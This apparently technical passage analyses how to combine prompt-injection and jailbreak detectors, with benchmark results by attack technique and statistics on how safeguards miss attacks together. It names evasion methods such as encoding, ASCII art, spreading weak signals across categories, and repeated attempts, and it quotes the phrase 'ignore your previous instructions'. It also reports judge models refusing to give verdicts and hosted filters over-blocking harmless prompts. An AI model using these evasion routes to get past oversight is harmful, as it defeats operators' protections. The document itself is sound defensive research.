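The first two rules use only the detectors' decisions and ignore how close each score came to its threshold. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion*, which is about identifying people, warns that these rules can reduce overall performance when the detectors differ greatly in quality.

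### The best possible score

Each combination of signals occurs with some frequency among attacks and some frequency among benign requests. The quotient of the two is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(s₁, s₂, … given an attack) / P(s₁, s₂, … given a benign request).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, for any limit on the FPR, flagging the requests with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many attacks as any other rule that uses the same signals.

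Flagging a combination of signals raises the false positive rate (FPR) by the share of benign requests that show that combination, and raises the detection rate by the share of attacks that show it. The operator catches the most attacks within an FPR limit by flagging combinations in order of their ratio of attack share to benign share, highest first, until the FPR reaches the limit.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to classifiers that answer yes or no. One of their examples has two classifiers, here called A and B, that are both better than chance:

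| Result | Share of attacks | Share of benign requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both flag | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Neither flags | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Only B flags | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only A flags | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

With an FPR limit of 20%, the best rule flags a request when A and B both fire or when neither does. This rule catches 70% of attacks, whereas A alone catches 60% at an FPR of 40%. Blocking whenever either detector fires catches 80% of attacks but also flags 90% of benign requests. A sum with positive weights can't express the best rule, because the total is always lowest when neither detector fires.

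An interaction term solves this. Two yes-or-no signals have four possible results, and a score with a constant, two weights and an interaction term can match the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all four. The right size for the term is

w₁₂ = ln(Λ₁₁Λ₀₀ / (Λ₁₀Λ₀₁)),

where Λ₁₀ is the likelihood ratio when only the first signal occurs, and so on. In the example it is 4.3. It is positive when the two signals go together more strongly in attacks than in benign requests, and negative in the opposite case. If the signals are independent within each class, it is zero and the logarithms of the separate likelihood ratios simply add up, which is the theoretical justification for a plain weighted sum.

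The number of possible joint results doubles with each yes-or-no detector added. Twenty detectors have more than a million, most of which would never appear in the training data. Barreno and colleagues could process 20 classifiers in under a minute, but estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. Operators therefore use a weighted sum with at most a few interaction terms, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that such a sum is optimal.

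*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) cites the lemma as the basis for a jailbreak detector. However, the lemma compares two fixed distributions, one for attacks and one for benign requests. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Detector for QTMS Radar and Noise Radar* (2020) describes a radar problem in which this condition fails. The operator doesn't know in advance how a target will alter the signal, and the likelihood-ratio detector is not the best one. Attackers also change their methods, so the best score for past attacks may work poorly on future ones.

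### How weak signals add up

Suppose an attack contains a little role-play, a mild override phrase and a short encoded string. Each of three detectors gives it a middling score that is 4 times as common among attacks as among benign requests. Bayes' rule converts such factors into a probability:

odds of an attack after seeing the signals = odds before × Λ.

If 0.1% of requests are attacks, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. For independent signals, the factors multiply:

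| Signals present | Combined factor | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None considered | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two | 16 | 1.6% |
| Three | 64 | 6.0% |
| Five | 1,024 | 50.6% |

An operator who wants to flag requests with at least a 5% chance of being attacks needs a factor of about 53. Each of the three detectors alone provides a factor well below that, so an attack spread over their categories passes all of them. A composite score flags it by multiplying the factors or adding their logarithms.

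But at 6% precision, about 94% of these alarms are still false. That precision may be good enough to send a request to an LLM judge, but it is probably too low to block one. The composite also catches only the attacks that show all three signs. If each sign appears independently in 40% of attacks and 10% of benign requests, all three appear together in 6.4% of attacks and 0.1% of benign requests. Blocking on any one sign would catch 78.4% of attacks but flag 27.1% of benign requests, or about 270,000 a day at a gateway that handles a million.

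### When detectors react to the same words

A security lecturer asks a model to explain to students why "ignore your previous instructions" works on some chatbots. A pattern rule, a word-weight classifier and a comparison with known attacks may all react to the quoted phrase. If the three always react together, they provide one piece of evidence, so the correct factor is 4 and the probability of an attack is 0.4%. A composite that treats them as independent uses a factor of 64 and gives this harmless prompt a probability of 6%, the same as the attack with three separate signs.

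The exact factor for overlapping signals is

Λ = Λ(s₁) × Λ(s₂, given s₁) × Λ(s₃, given s₁ and s₂).

If the second detector contributes a factor of only 1.5 once the result of the first is known, and the third contributes 1.2, the combined factor is 7.2 and the probability is 0.7%. Logistic regression trained on enough such prompts would learn smaller weights. But if the lecturer's prompt and a real attack produce the same scores, no formula can separate them. The operator then needs another signal, such as a judge that distinguishes quoting an instruction from giving one.

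The same overlap affects missed attacks. If two detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether detectors' errors are independent. The test used actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database, which resemble gateway requests only loosely. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent,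 but they both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln(P) / ln(g), where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Any two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and rules plus one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. This favours pairing detectors that work differently, although Yang did not establish that the rules and judges were independent, or test them against an adaptive attacker. Each detector must also detect well to be useful, and the rules missed 52.9% on a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they were not written for.

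A detector's standalone accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. In Yang's test, an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

Some of the correlation arises because certain attacks are hard for every detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an open model, using the same search algorithm to optimise attacks against each one separately. The guard model stopped nearly everything. Among the other safeguards, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how hard it was to elicit each harmful behaviour from the undefended model removed 71% of the association between safeguards. Each safeguard faced its own prompts, so these figures reflect shared weaknesses to the same harmful goals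 rather than to the same text.

Language models also share errors outside security. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when both are accurate overall, and about two percentage points more likely when they come from the same company. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore mean that the judges share a larger proportion of the remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote does not show which model that is.

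### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

Vendors usually publish a detection rate for each product, not how often two products catch the same attacks. The separate rates still limit what the pair can do. Let x be the share of attacks that both detectors flag. If either may block, the combined detection rate is

d₁ + d₂ − x,

since adding the two rates counts the shared attacks twice. The overlap x can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates, so the combined rate is at least the larger one. The overlap also can't be negative, and no rate can exceed 1. Therefore

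max(d₁, d₂) ≤ d(any) ≤ min(1, d₁ + d₂).

If both must agree, the combined rate is x itself. The first formula can't exceed 1, so x must be at least d₁ + d₂ − 1, which gives

max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) ≤ d(all) ≤ min(d₁, d₂).

The same bounds apply to false-positive rates. Suppose detector A catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, and detector B catches 60% at 2%:

| Rule and rate | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
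|---|---|---|---|
| Any may block: detection | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Any may block: FPR | 2% | 2.98% | 3% |
| All must agree: detection | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| All must agree: FPR | 0% | 0.02% | 1% |

A and B can overlap to a different degree on attacks than on benign requests. In the worst case for "any may block", B catches no attacks that A misses and flags an entirely different set of benign requests, so the FPR triples. In the best case, the pair catches every attack at a 2% FPR. An operator can find out which case is closer by running both detectors on the same labelled requests and counting how many are flagged by both, only A, only B, or neither. The fair comparison is then with A alone at a lower threshold, which might catch as many attacks with the same number of false alarms.

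Under an "any may block" rule, assuming that two detectors raise false alarms independently is cautious when their false-positive rates are low. Independence gives nearly the highest possible combined FPR, and overlap between their false alarms can usefully lower it. Assuming independence is optimistic for missed attacks, because if the detectors' misses are positively correlated, the pair detects fewer attacks than it would if they were independent.

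The bounds also hold only if both detectors examine the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a false-refusal rate of 60% from safeguards measured one at a time, but the assembled stack had a rate of 83%. Some of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's output, which may have affected the result. A gateway can avoid this problem by giving every input detector its own copy of the request.

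### Many checks and many attempts

If three independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and any one of them can block a request, together they block 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of benign requests. At a million benign requests a day, that is 29,700 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for a single detector. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator would have to lower each detector's false positive rate to about 0.33% by raising its threshold, which also lowers its detection rate.

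The same applies to a long document scanned in chunks. If ten chunks each have an FPR of 0.5% and their errors are independent, the FPR for the whole document is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%. Chunks of one document usually share a subject and style, so the real figure should be lower, but it cannot be below 0.5%. An operator who wants 0.5% for the whole document needs about 0.05% per chunk if errors are independent. A threshold chosen on short prompts will flag too many long documents because they have more chunks.

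Repeated attempts can also make a missed attack more likely. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and about 95% in 60 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the detector instead always misses the same 5% of attacks and always catches the rest, an attacker who sends one attack 60 times still has only a 5% chance of getting it through.

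Real attempts fall somewhere between these extremes. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the harmful behaviour the attack aimed for accounted for 69% of the variation in success. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites research that found that success over k attempts follows the curve A − B·e^(−ck). For fully independent attempts, A and B would both be 1, so a lower A means some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them.

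Counting alarms for each user helps here. At a 95% detection rate, suspending an account at its fifth alarm reduces the chance of at least one success from 95% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), again assuming independent attempts. At a 1% FPR, a harmless user would reach five alarms after about 500 requests on average, so the count should expire after a while. The policy works only if the application passes a user ID to the gateway.

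### Why scores cannot simply be added

A detector's score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of attacks, so that 80% of requests with a score of 0.8 are attacks. Calibration depends on the mix of requests. If half of the calibration data are attacks, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4. At a gateway where 0.1% of requests are attacks, a request with the same score has only a 0.4% probability of being an attack. Three detectors could therefore each output 0.8, stay below a threshold of 0.9, and supply the three weak signals in the earlier example.

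Adding these scores gives 2.4, which is not a probability. Other scores aren't on the same scale. A linear SVM might output numbers from −3 to 3, while a cosine similarity of 0.6 might be ordinary for harmless text. In a plain sum, the detector with the widest range has the most influence, whether or not it is the most reliable.

*Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), which compares methods of identifying people by the area around the eye, describes the standard remedy. Calibration converts each score to a log-likelihood ratio, which has the same meaning for every detector. For a score p that is already a calibrated probability, the conversion is

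ln Λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(π / (1 − π)),

where π is the share of attacks in the calibration data. For raw scores, logistic regression can learn a constant and a multiplier from labelled examples. The converted scores can then be added if they are independent within each class. If they overlap, the operator should fit one regression to all of them together, as *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) does for several recognition systems, so that the weights reflect some of the overlap.

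Guard models need this correction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. They sorted each model's predictions into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. On prompts, even the best model had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Several models put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts (F1 combines precision and detection rate) but a calibration error of 34.9%. Its labels were mostly right, but its confidence was unsuitable for adding to other evidence. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. An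 operator who combines such services has to calibrate them separately.

A detector can also have a low overall calibration error while confidently missing many attacks. Suppose it gives a score of 0.001 to all 999,000 benign requests and to 500 of the 1,000 attacks. In that group, the score predicts that 0.1% of requests are attacks and the actual rate is 0.05%, so the error is only 0.05 percentage points even though the detector has missed half the attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) proves a general version of this point for prompt-injection detectors and proposes measuring the confidence of missed attacks separately. In a composite score, a confident miss can also cancel correct warnings from other detectors because its contribution is strongly negative.

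### Learned weights after the traffic changes

With exact likelihood ratios, extra signals can never make the best score worse, because the score can be computed without them. This guarantee doesn't hold when the weights are estimated. On four standard datasets unrelated to security, Barreno and colleagues' combination of five classifiers did better on held-out data than each classifier alone. But the held-out data came from the same source as the training data, and the researchers say it is uncertain how robust the method is to estimation errors.

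Suppose an operator combines an encoder that catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 1% with a rule that flags encoded text. In the training data, encoded text appears in 20% of attacks but only 0.1% of benign prompts, so the rule has a likelihood ratio of 200 and gets a weight large enough to block a request by itself. If the two signals are independent, the combination catches 84% of attacks at an FPR of 1.1%.

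The operator then deploys it in a tool for programmers, where 5% of benign requests contain encoded text. The rule's true likelihood ratio falls to 4, but its weight stays the same. The combination still catches 84% of attacks, but its FPR is now 5.95%. The encoder alone would have stayed at 80% detection and a 1% FPR, assuming the new traffic did not affect it. For most operators, four extra points of detection would not justify almost six times as many false alarms. A signal can also lose value when attackers stop using the wording that gave it a high weight.

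A new threshold may restore the FPR without a change to the weights, but the right threshold depends on the benign requests used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated instructions may have a very different FPR on real chatbot traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions, and found that this rate did not hold on other benign collections. An operator should therefore check both the weights and the threshold on recent traffic from the application, and keep the best single detector for comparison.

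### Attacks spread over several turns

Even a perfectly accurate score for a single request misses evidence that builds up over a conversation. Suppose four messages each contain one mild role-play phrase that scores 0.5, and the gateway blocks at 0.7. If the gateway scores only the newest message, it lets all four through. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because an average can't exceed the highest score, however many turns there are. Corll proved this for weighted averages and found that five of nine handwritten attacks passed for this reason.

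The theory of independent evidence suggests adding the log-likelihood ratios of successive turns. CUSUM, a method for detecting changes in a series of measurements, keeps a similar running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + ln Λₖ),

where Λₖ is the likelihood ratio of turn k. Harmless turns lower the total, but never below zero, so a long innocent opening does not build up credit that hides a later attack. Three turns with a factor of 4 each would again reach 64, but only if they were independent. Someone writing a play with a chatbot may use the same role-play phrase in every message, and repetition then adds much less evidence than the sum implies.

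Corll's own formula for gateways uses pattern rules in five categories, with a weight for each. A turn's score is the sum of the weights that match, up to 1. The conversation's score is

highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1),

plus bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical repeated messages. The gateway blocks at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in one category reach 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If one turn scores 0.3, another scores 0.5 in a different category and the other two score zero, the total is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875.

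Because the formula includes the share of matching turns, a single match raises the score more in a short conversation. A role-play phrase that scores 0.5 gives a four-turn conversation a score of 0.61, which passes, but gives a two-turn conversation 0.725, which the gateway blocks. Corll attributes 15 of the formula's missed attacks to benign opening turns that lowered the share.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations. Nearly all the benign conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT, but the attacks were synthetic. Corll built most of the attacks from sentences in the formula's own categories, which probably made them easier to catch than attacks worded differently. Corll states that the final test and the tuning used separate data, but the tuning chart lists exactly the same numbers of attacks and benign conversations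 as the test, so it is unclear whether the data were separate.

The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the conversation moves gradually towards a harmful subject in ordinary language. No turn matched a pattern, so every score was zero and the formula had nothing to accumulate. Detecting these attacks requires a signal that responds to the direction of the whole conversation, such as a language model that reads all the turns together.

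## Benchmarks of single detectors on plain, encoded and combined attacks

The gain from combining detectors depends on what each one misses and wrongly flags. BELLS-O, whose researchers don't sell guardrails, measures both for 33 systems from 17 developers. It tests 19 of them on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Five of these are dedicated detectors: Lakera Guard, PIGuard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and the two Prompt Guard 2 models. The other 14 are general-purpose models used as LLM judges, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

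Every judge received the same short prompt, which asked whether the text was harmful and allowed only 1 or 0 as an answer. BELLS-O reports one detection rate and one FPR per system, so it compares detectors at their usual settings rather than at an equal FPR.

### Plain harmful requests

Waibl and colleagues gave 24 systems 1,100 undisguised harmful requests, 100 from each of 11 categories such as cyber attacks and self-harm, along with 300 harmless ones. These are some of the results:

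| System | Type | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial detector | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b is not statistically significant. ShieldGemma-2B, the judge in Rao and colleagues' pipeline, missed more than four-fifths of the requests, although it might do better with guidelines written for the application.

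Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the requests that the researchers had chosen as unmistakably harmless. Its false positive rate on this test was 16.0% about six months earlier, and Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update most likely explains the rise. An operator who rents a detector should therefore remeasure its error rates periodically, because they can change even if the gateway's settings stay the same.

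No wording of the judge's prompt suited every model. A longer prompt that described a content policy raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The main results all use the short prompt, so they understate the accuracy Claude Sonnet 4.6 can reach.

Test data written by language models can also inflate particular judges' scores. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97% and led by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts, and the researchers suspected that the judge was detecting traces of its own family's style. After they had another model paraphrase the prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

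### Harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

BELLS-O uses four sets of jailbreaks with 19,049 prompts in total. For the in-house set, Waibl and colleagues disguised 620 harmful and 100 harmless questions in nine ways each, which gave 6,406 prompts after they discarded 74 bad translations. The BET set has 9,069 prompts that layer several techniques. WildJailbreak, a public set, contributes 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. In-the-Wild contains 1,364 jailbreaks that people actually used and no harmless prompts.

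| System | Type | Mean detection rate | Mean FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General | 68.2% | 6.1% |

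LLM Guard caught about 63% of the attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of about 50%. One Prompt Guard 2 model caught about 52% at an FPR of about 31%, and the other caught about 44% at an FPR of about 26%. The median FPR was 50.4% for the five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the 14 general models. All of these rates come from a single run.

GPT-5.2 caught slightly fewer attacks than Lakera Guard but was far better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. That comparison depends on labelling by intent, which treats a harmless question as benign even when it is wrapped. If every wrapped prompt counted as an attack, Lakera Guard's mean detection rate would be about 94% and GPT-5.2's about 84%. GPT-5.2's rate would fall further because each harmless question it correctly let through would become a miss. The four sets would then contain no benign prompts, so the FPR would have to be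 measured on other prompts, such as the 300 plain harmless requests, where it is 20.3% for Lakera Guard and 0.3% for GPT-5.2. Labelling by form would cut Lakera Guard's apparent FPR by three-quarters and widen its lead in detection from 5 points to 10.

Newer and larger judges mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4 had a lower FPR and a lower detection rate than GPT-5.2, and so did the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model compared with the 3-billion one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected about as many attacks as Sonnet 4.5, with an FPR of 14.4%, down from 25.6%. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking of individual judges is dated.

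Some false alarms came from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which stopped thousands of prompts before they reached the Claude models used as judges. BELLS-O counts each stop as a verdict of "harmful". Without the stops, Claude Sonnet 4.6's FPR would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. An operator who uses a hosted model as a judge also gets the provider's filter, which may react to the form of a request even if the judge does not.

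Other judges often gave no usable answer. The small open model gpt-oss-20b returned no verdict on 24.9% of the jailbreak and injection prompts, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of 1 or 0. BELLS-O excludes these prompts from its rates. A gateway has to allow or block every request, and if it blocks those that get no verdict, its detection rate and FPR may both be well above the published figures.

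Judges also cost more. At the prices Waibl and colleagues paid, a million requests would cost about $1,050 with GPT-5.2, $105 with GPT-5-mini and $66 with PIGuard. The PIGuard figure is for processing one request at a time, and batching would probably reduce it considerably.

### Error rates by technique

The in-house set applies each disguise to the same questions, so it shows which techniques cause the errors. The table gives the median for the five dedicated detectors and the 14 general models. The detection rate and the FPR in a row may come from different systems.

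| Technique | Dedicated: detection | Dedicated: FPR | General: detection | General: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, such as Base64 or a letter shift | 54.7% | 43.0% | 91.4% | 2.1% |
| Translation into a less common language | 16.6% | 8.1% | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| Request inside JSON, XML or Markdown | 89.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 43.5% |
| ASCII art (letters drawn with characters) | 43.1% | 44.0% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
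| Sensitive words split or altered | 38.4% | 51.0% | 91.0% | 0.5% |
| Nonsense text added at the end | 10.3% | 4.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| Role-play and persuasion | 70.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| Request after harmless questions and answers | 5.6% | 1.0% | 91.7% | 0.5% |
| Request among harmless questions and answers | 6.5% | 5.0% | 89.4% | 1.0% |

In most rows, the dedicated detectors' false positive rate is close to their detection rate. When they detect a disguise, they flag the prompt whether or not its content is harmful. A prompt that places a harmful question among ordinary questions and answers has little unusual about its form, and PIGuard and both Prompt Guard models caught less than 7% of these prompts. Lakera Guard caught about 92% of them but also flagged 41% to 49% of the harmless ones.

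The detectors behaved very differently on encoded prompts, which the median does not show. PIGuard flagged 79.5% of harmful encoded prompts and 79.0% of harmless ones, which suggests that it reacts to the encoding itself. Both Prompt Guard models flagged no encoded prompts, harmful or harmless. This is correct by Meta's definition, because an encoded harmful question contains no attempt to override earlier instructions, but an operator who expects the models to catch hidden requests would get no protection from them on these prompts.

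GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of the harmful encoded prompts and flagged none of the 100 harmless ones, so it must have recovered at least part of their meaning. GPT-5-mini caught only 29.0%, and Mistral Large 3 caught 52.7%. BELLS-O pools several encodings in this result, so a judge may detect attacks well in one encoding and miss them completely in another.

BELLS-O gave the detectors the encoded text without decoding it. A gateway that decodes Base64 or a letter shift before scanning would give its detectors the original plain-text question. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of the hand-written plain requests and 94.7% of the synthetic ones, the two groups that the in-house jailbreaks start from. Decoding first and then running a guard model might therefore do about as well on these encodings as the best judges, at lower cost, but BELLS-O did not test this directly.

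ASCII art was the hardest technique to detect overall, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the attacks that used it. Of the other two, LLM Guard caught 100% and PIGuard caught 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless examples. Among the general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 44.4% and flagged a third of the harmless examples.

It is unclear how much danger the missed ASCII art poses. Waibl and colleagues drew the entire prompt as ASCII art, whereas the best-known version of the attack draws only the sensitive words. BELLS-O tests detectors without a model behind them, so its results don't show whether any model would have understood and answered these prompts. If the judge can't read the ASCII art, the chatbot may not be able to either, but a gateway shouldn't rely on that if the model it protects is more capable than its judge.

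Requests inside JSON, XML or Markdown caused false alarms even among the general models, with a median FPR of 43.5%. Some of these wrappers imitate a policy file and include instructions to disregard safety training, which gives a judge some reason to flag even an innocent question. GPT-5-mini still caught 92.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, so a judge can distinguish the two despite the wrapper.

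Disguising the requests made little difference to how well the strongest judges detected them, except when the disguise was ASCII art. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of the plain requests and 88.8% to 96.5% of the disguised ones, depending on which of the other eight techniques was used.

### Several techniques in one prompt

BET (Behavior Elicitation Tool) builds prompts from a library of 148 components. Seventy-three change how a prompt frames its request, for example by setting it in a fictional world, and 75 change the wording, for example by putting it in the past tense. Waibl and colleagues applied 843 configurations to ten harmful requests and one harmless request. Each configuration contains one, two, or at least three components.

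| System | Detection: one component | Detection: pair | Detection: three or more | FPR: one component | FPR: pair | FPR: three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 dedicated detectors | 58.9% | 64.1% | 78.8% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 76.6% |
| Median of 14 general models | 85.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| PIGuard | 68.2% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 70.3% | 86.0% | 95.3% |
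| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 90.8% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

As the attacks layered more techniques, all five dedicated detectors flagged more of them at each step, probably because a prompt with three unusual features has three chances to trigger a detector. False alarms rose by about as much. PIGuard flagged the harmless request slightly more often than the harmful ones at every level, so on this set its score is not useful for judging intent.

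The general models' detection rates changed less, but their median FPR rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. Even a judge that can usually identify the request inside a wrapper may flag a harmless one if it has enough layers around it. GPT-5.4 made this error less often than most, with an FPR of 5.0% on the most complex prompts.

These results do not rule out that an attack spread over several categories can pass detectors that each look for one. BET adds each technique at full strength, whereas such an attack would use small amounts of several techniques, each too weak to cross a threshold. The detectors are also broad classifiers that each cover many kinds of attack. A test would need separate detectors for encoding, role-play and overrides, as well as attacks in which each element is deliberately faint, and BELLS-O contains neither.

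Results on the BET set are also less precise than its size suggests. Its 8,233 harmful prompts come from only ten requests, and Waibl and colleagues estimate that this clustering inflates the variance by a factor of about 53, so the prompts provide only as much information as roughly 155 independent ones. All 836 harmless prompts wrap the same sentence, and a different sentence could give quite different FPRs.

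### Prompt injection and the value of a second detector

PIGuard does much better at detecting prompt injection, the task its developers built it for. BELLS-O tests this on two public datasets, deepset's *Prompt Injections* and *Prompt Injection Malignant*, which together contain 462 attacks and 1,766 benign prompts.

| System | deepset: detection / FPR | Malignant: detection / FPR | Mean: detection / FPR |
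|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 91.6% / 16.0% | 99.5% / 12.8% | 95.6% / 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 85.2% / 0.0% | 99.0% / 0.6% | 92.1% / 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.5% / 3.6% | 93.9% / 1.7% | 69.2% / 2.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 22.8% / 0.3% | 93.5% / 0.2% | 58.2% / 0.3% |

The dedicated detectors' lead over the judges comes almost entirely from the deepset set, whose English and German prompts often request something harmless. The judges were instructed to check for harm, not injection. On the Malignant set, GPT-5.2 reached 96.0% at an FPR of 1.2%. Both sets were public before PIGuard's release, so its training data may include some of the test prompts.

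Lakera Guard's lead over PIGuard in detection isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whereas its FPR is nearly 50 times as high. An operator could still consider running both. BELLS-O doesn't report how often they catch the same injections, but the separate rates set limits on what the pair can do:

| Rule | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard alone | 92.1% | 0.3% |
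| Either may block | 95.6% to 100% | 14.4% to 14.7% |
| Both must agree | 87.7% to 92.1% | 0% to 0.3% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before blocking can reduce the false positive rate by at most 0.3 points and may reduce detection by 4.4 points, so it has little benefit. Blocking when either detector flags a prompt increases detection by between 3.5 and 7.9 points, but it also raises the false positive rate by at least 14 points. For most operators, PIGuard alone is the better choice, at least if their traffic resembles these two sets.

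To calculate the detection rate when either PIGuard or Lakera Guard can block a prompt, we would need to know how many attacks PIGuard misses but Lakera Guard catches. For the false positive rate (FPR), we would need to know how many benign prompts PIGuard allows but Lakera Guard blocks.

Waibl and colleagues publish counts of this kind for plain harmful requests, and they show how much detectors overlap. Qwen3Guard missed 56 of the 1,100 requests, and the published counts imply these results when a second system may also block:

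| Partner for Qwen3Guard | Partner's type | Missed by both | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56 | 94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Guard model | 47 | 95.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 44 | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 33 | 97.0% |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 31 | 97.2% |

Each of the four partners has a detection rate of about 93% on its own. If their errors were independent of Qwen3Guard's, each would share only about four misses with it, but they actually share eight to twelve times as many. General models still catch more of the requests Qwen3Guard misses than a second guard model does, which agrees with Yang's finding that different kinds of detector overlap less. Adding gpt-oss-120b would catch 23 more of the 1,100 harmful requests and raise the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.3%.

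### Harmless wording and low false-positive rates

The benign prompts in BELLS-O are either plainly innocent or fully wrapped in a jailbreak. Many hard negatives lie between the two, such as a programmer's question about an "ignore" setting. Li and Liu built the NotInject test set for these cases when they introduced PIGuard. It has 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three words that often appear in injections.

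Leading detectors' accuracy on NotInject fell to about 60%. Every prompt in the set is harmless, so their FPR was about 40%. Shire and Kim's trained detectors had a similar FPR on the study's own harmless security prompts. A detector with a very low FPR on general instructions may therefore be unusable in a product for security staff.

Li and Liu designed PIGuard's training to stop it from reacting to single words, and it did better than earlier detectors on NotInject. But it still flagged 58.5% of harmless questions in jailbreak wrappers, so the improvement doesn't extend to all harmless text that looks suspicious. NotInject tests isolated words, whereas a wrapper may contain whole paragraphs that resemble an attack. An operator should test for both kinds of false alarm.

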